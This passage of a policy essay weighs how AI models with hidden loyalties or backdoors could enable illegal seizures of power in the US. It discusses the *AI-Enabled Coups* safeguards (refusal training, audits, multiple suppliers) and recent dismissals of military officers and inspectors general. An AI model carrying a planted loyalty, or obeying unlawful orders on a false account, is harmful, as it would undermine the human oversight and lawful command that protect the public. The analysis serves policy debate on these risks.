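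The department's fear of a "poisoned" model was not absurd, since it is a version of the same concern. But it applied to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. A state-owned developer could also plant a hidden loyalty, and its overseers would work for the same government.

Exclusive access is partly a result of safety measures. OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra and the government's early access under the June executive order make sense as defences against criminals and foreign spies, but they also give a few people capabilities that legislators and courts lack. For now, several developers are close enough in capability that no group is likely to hold such an advantage for long, and a single national project would remove that protection.

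### Safeguards on the government's own use

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, let outsiders audit those models for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most capable systems. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

German law requires soldiers to refuse criminal orders, which is a precedent for training models to refuse. But a soldier can look at the situation, and may later have to explain the decision to a court. A model may have only its user's account of the situation. It could refuse a lawful order during a real attack, or obey an unlawful one because someone described it falsely.

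The September ruling creates another obstacle. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, the department could exclude a supplier for openly training its model not to assist in a coup. The department would have to argue that this training made the model unreliable for lawful work, which would be embarrassing but perhaps possible. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought that Congress never meant the law to cover a company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

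Buying from several suppliers is a more practical safeguard, because a hidden loyalty in one model would not affect the whole army. It costs more, and it works only if the models are independent. Models from two companies could inherit the same flaw if both were trained on the outputs of the same older model.

Forethought's 2026 proposals for government use, such as shared authorisation of autonomous weapons and outside audits of a government-led project, are also meant to limit misuse by the state. Forethought wants Congress to have technical experts, who could help members judge whether a classified system does what the department claims.

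These proposals would make secret misuse harder. Their common weakness is that the president may be able to choose and dismiss most of the people involved. Requiring three officials to approve an order adds little protection if all three expect to lose their jobs for refusing.

### The officers dismissed in 2025

On 21 February 2025 President Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, less than halfway through a four-year term. Defense Secretary Hegseth removed the head of the navy, Admiral Lisa Franchetti, and the air force's second most senior officer the same day. In April Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who ran the NSA. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, lost his post in August. Two months earlier, his agency's early assessment of American strikes on Iran had contradicted the president's account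 of their success.

The officers left and the armed forces obeyed their successors, so civilian control was complete by the usual definition. The law lets a president replace the chairman at any time, and a president who could not choose his commanders could hardly command the armed forces. But nobody accused Brown of open opposition like General MacArthur's.

The checks outside that chain of command weakened at the same time. Hegseth replaced senior military lawyers, who advise commanders on whether orders are legal, and said he did not want lawyers to act as "roadblocks". In January 2025 Trump had dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

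Congress did little to resist. Five former defense secretaries asked it to hold hearings on the dismissals. In April 2025 the Senate confirmed Dan Caine as Brown's successor, although he needed a presidential waiver because he had held none of the posts the law normally requires. The following March, the law required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered before designating Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that he had sent committees six identical letters that did not discuss any, and Congress did not ask for more.

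The NSA now decides which AI models the government should test, and the president can dismiss its director as suddenly as he dismissed Haugh. If state ownership also gave the president control of the developers, he could dismiss the people running the models just as suddenly. An officer who doubts an order can at least delay, ask for legal advice or resign in public, but an AI system that replaced the officer might do none of these.

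Congress could try to give one of the keys to an autonomous weapon to someone the president cannot dismiss, but the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission has made that harder inside the executive branch. Congress probably could not give the key to its own official, because the court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Congress can still ban particular uses of AI, refuse to fund them, and send its own experts to check whether the department complies.
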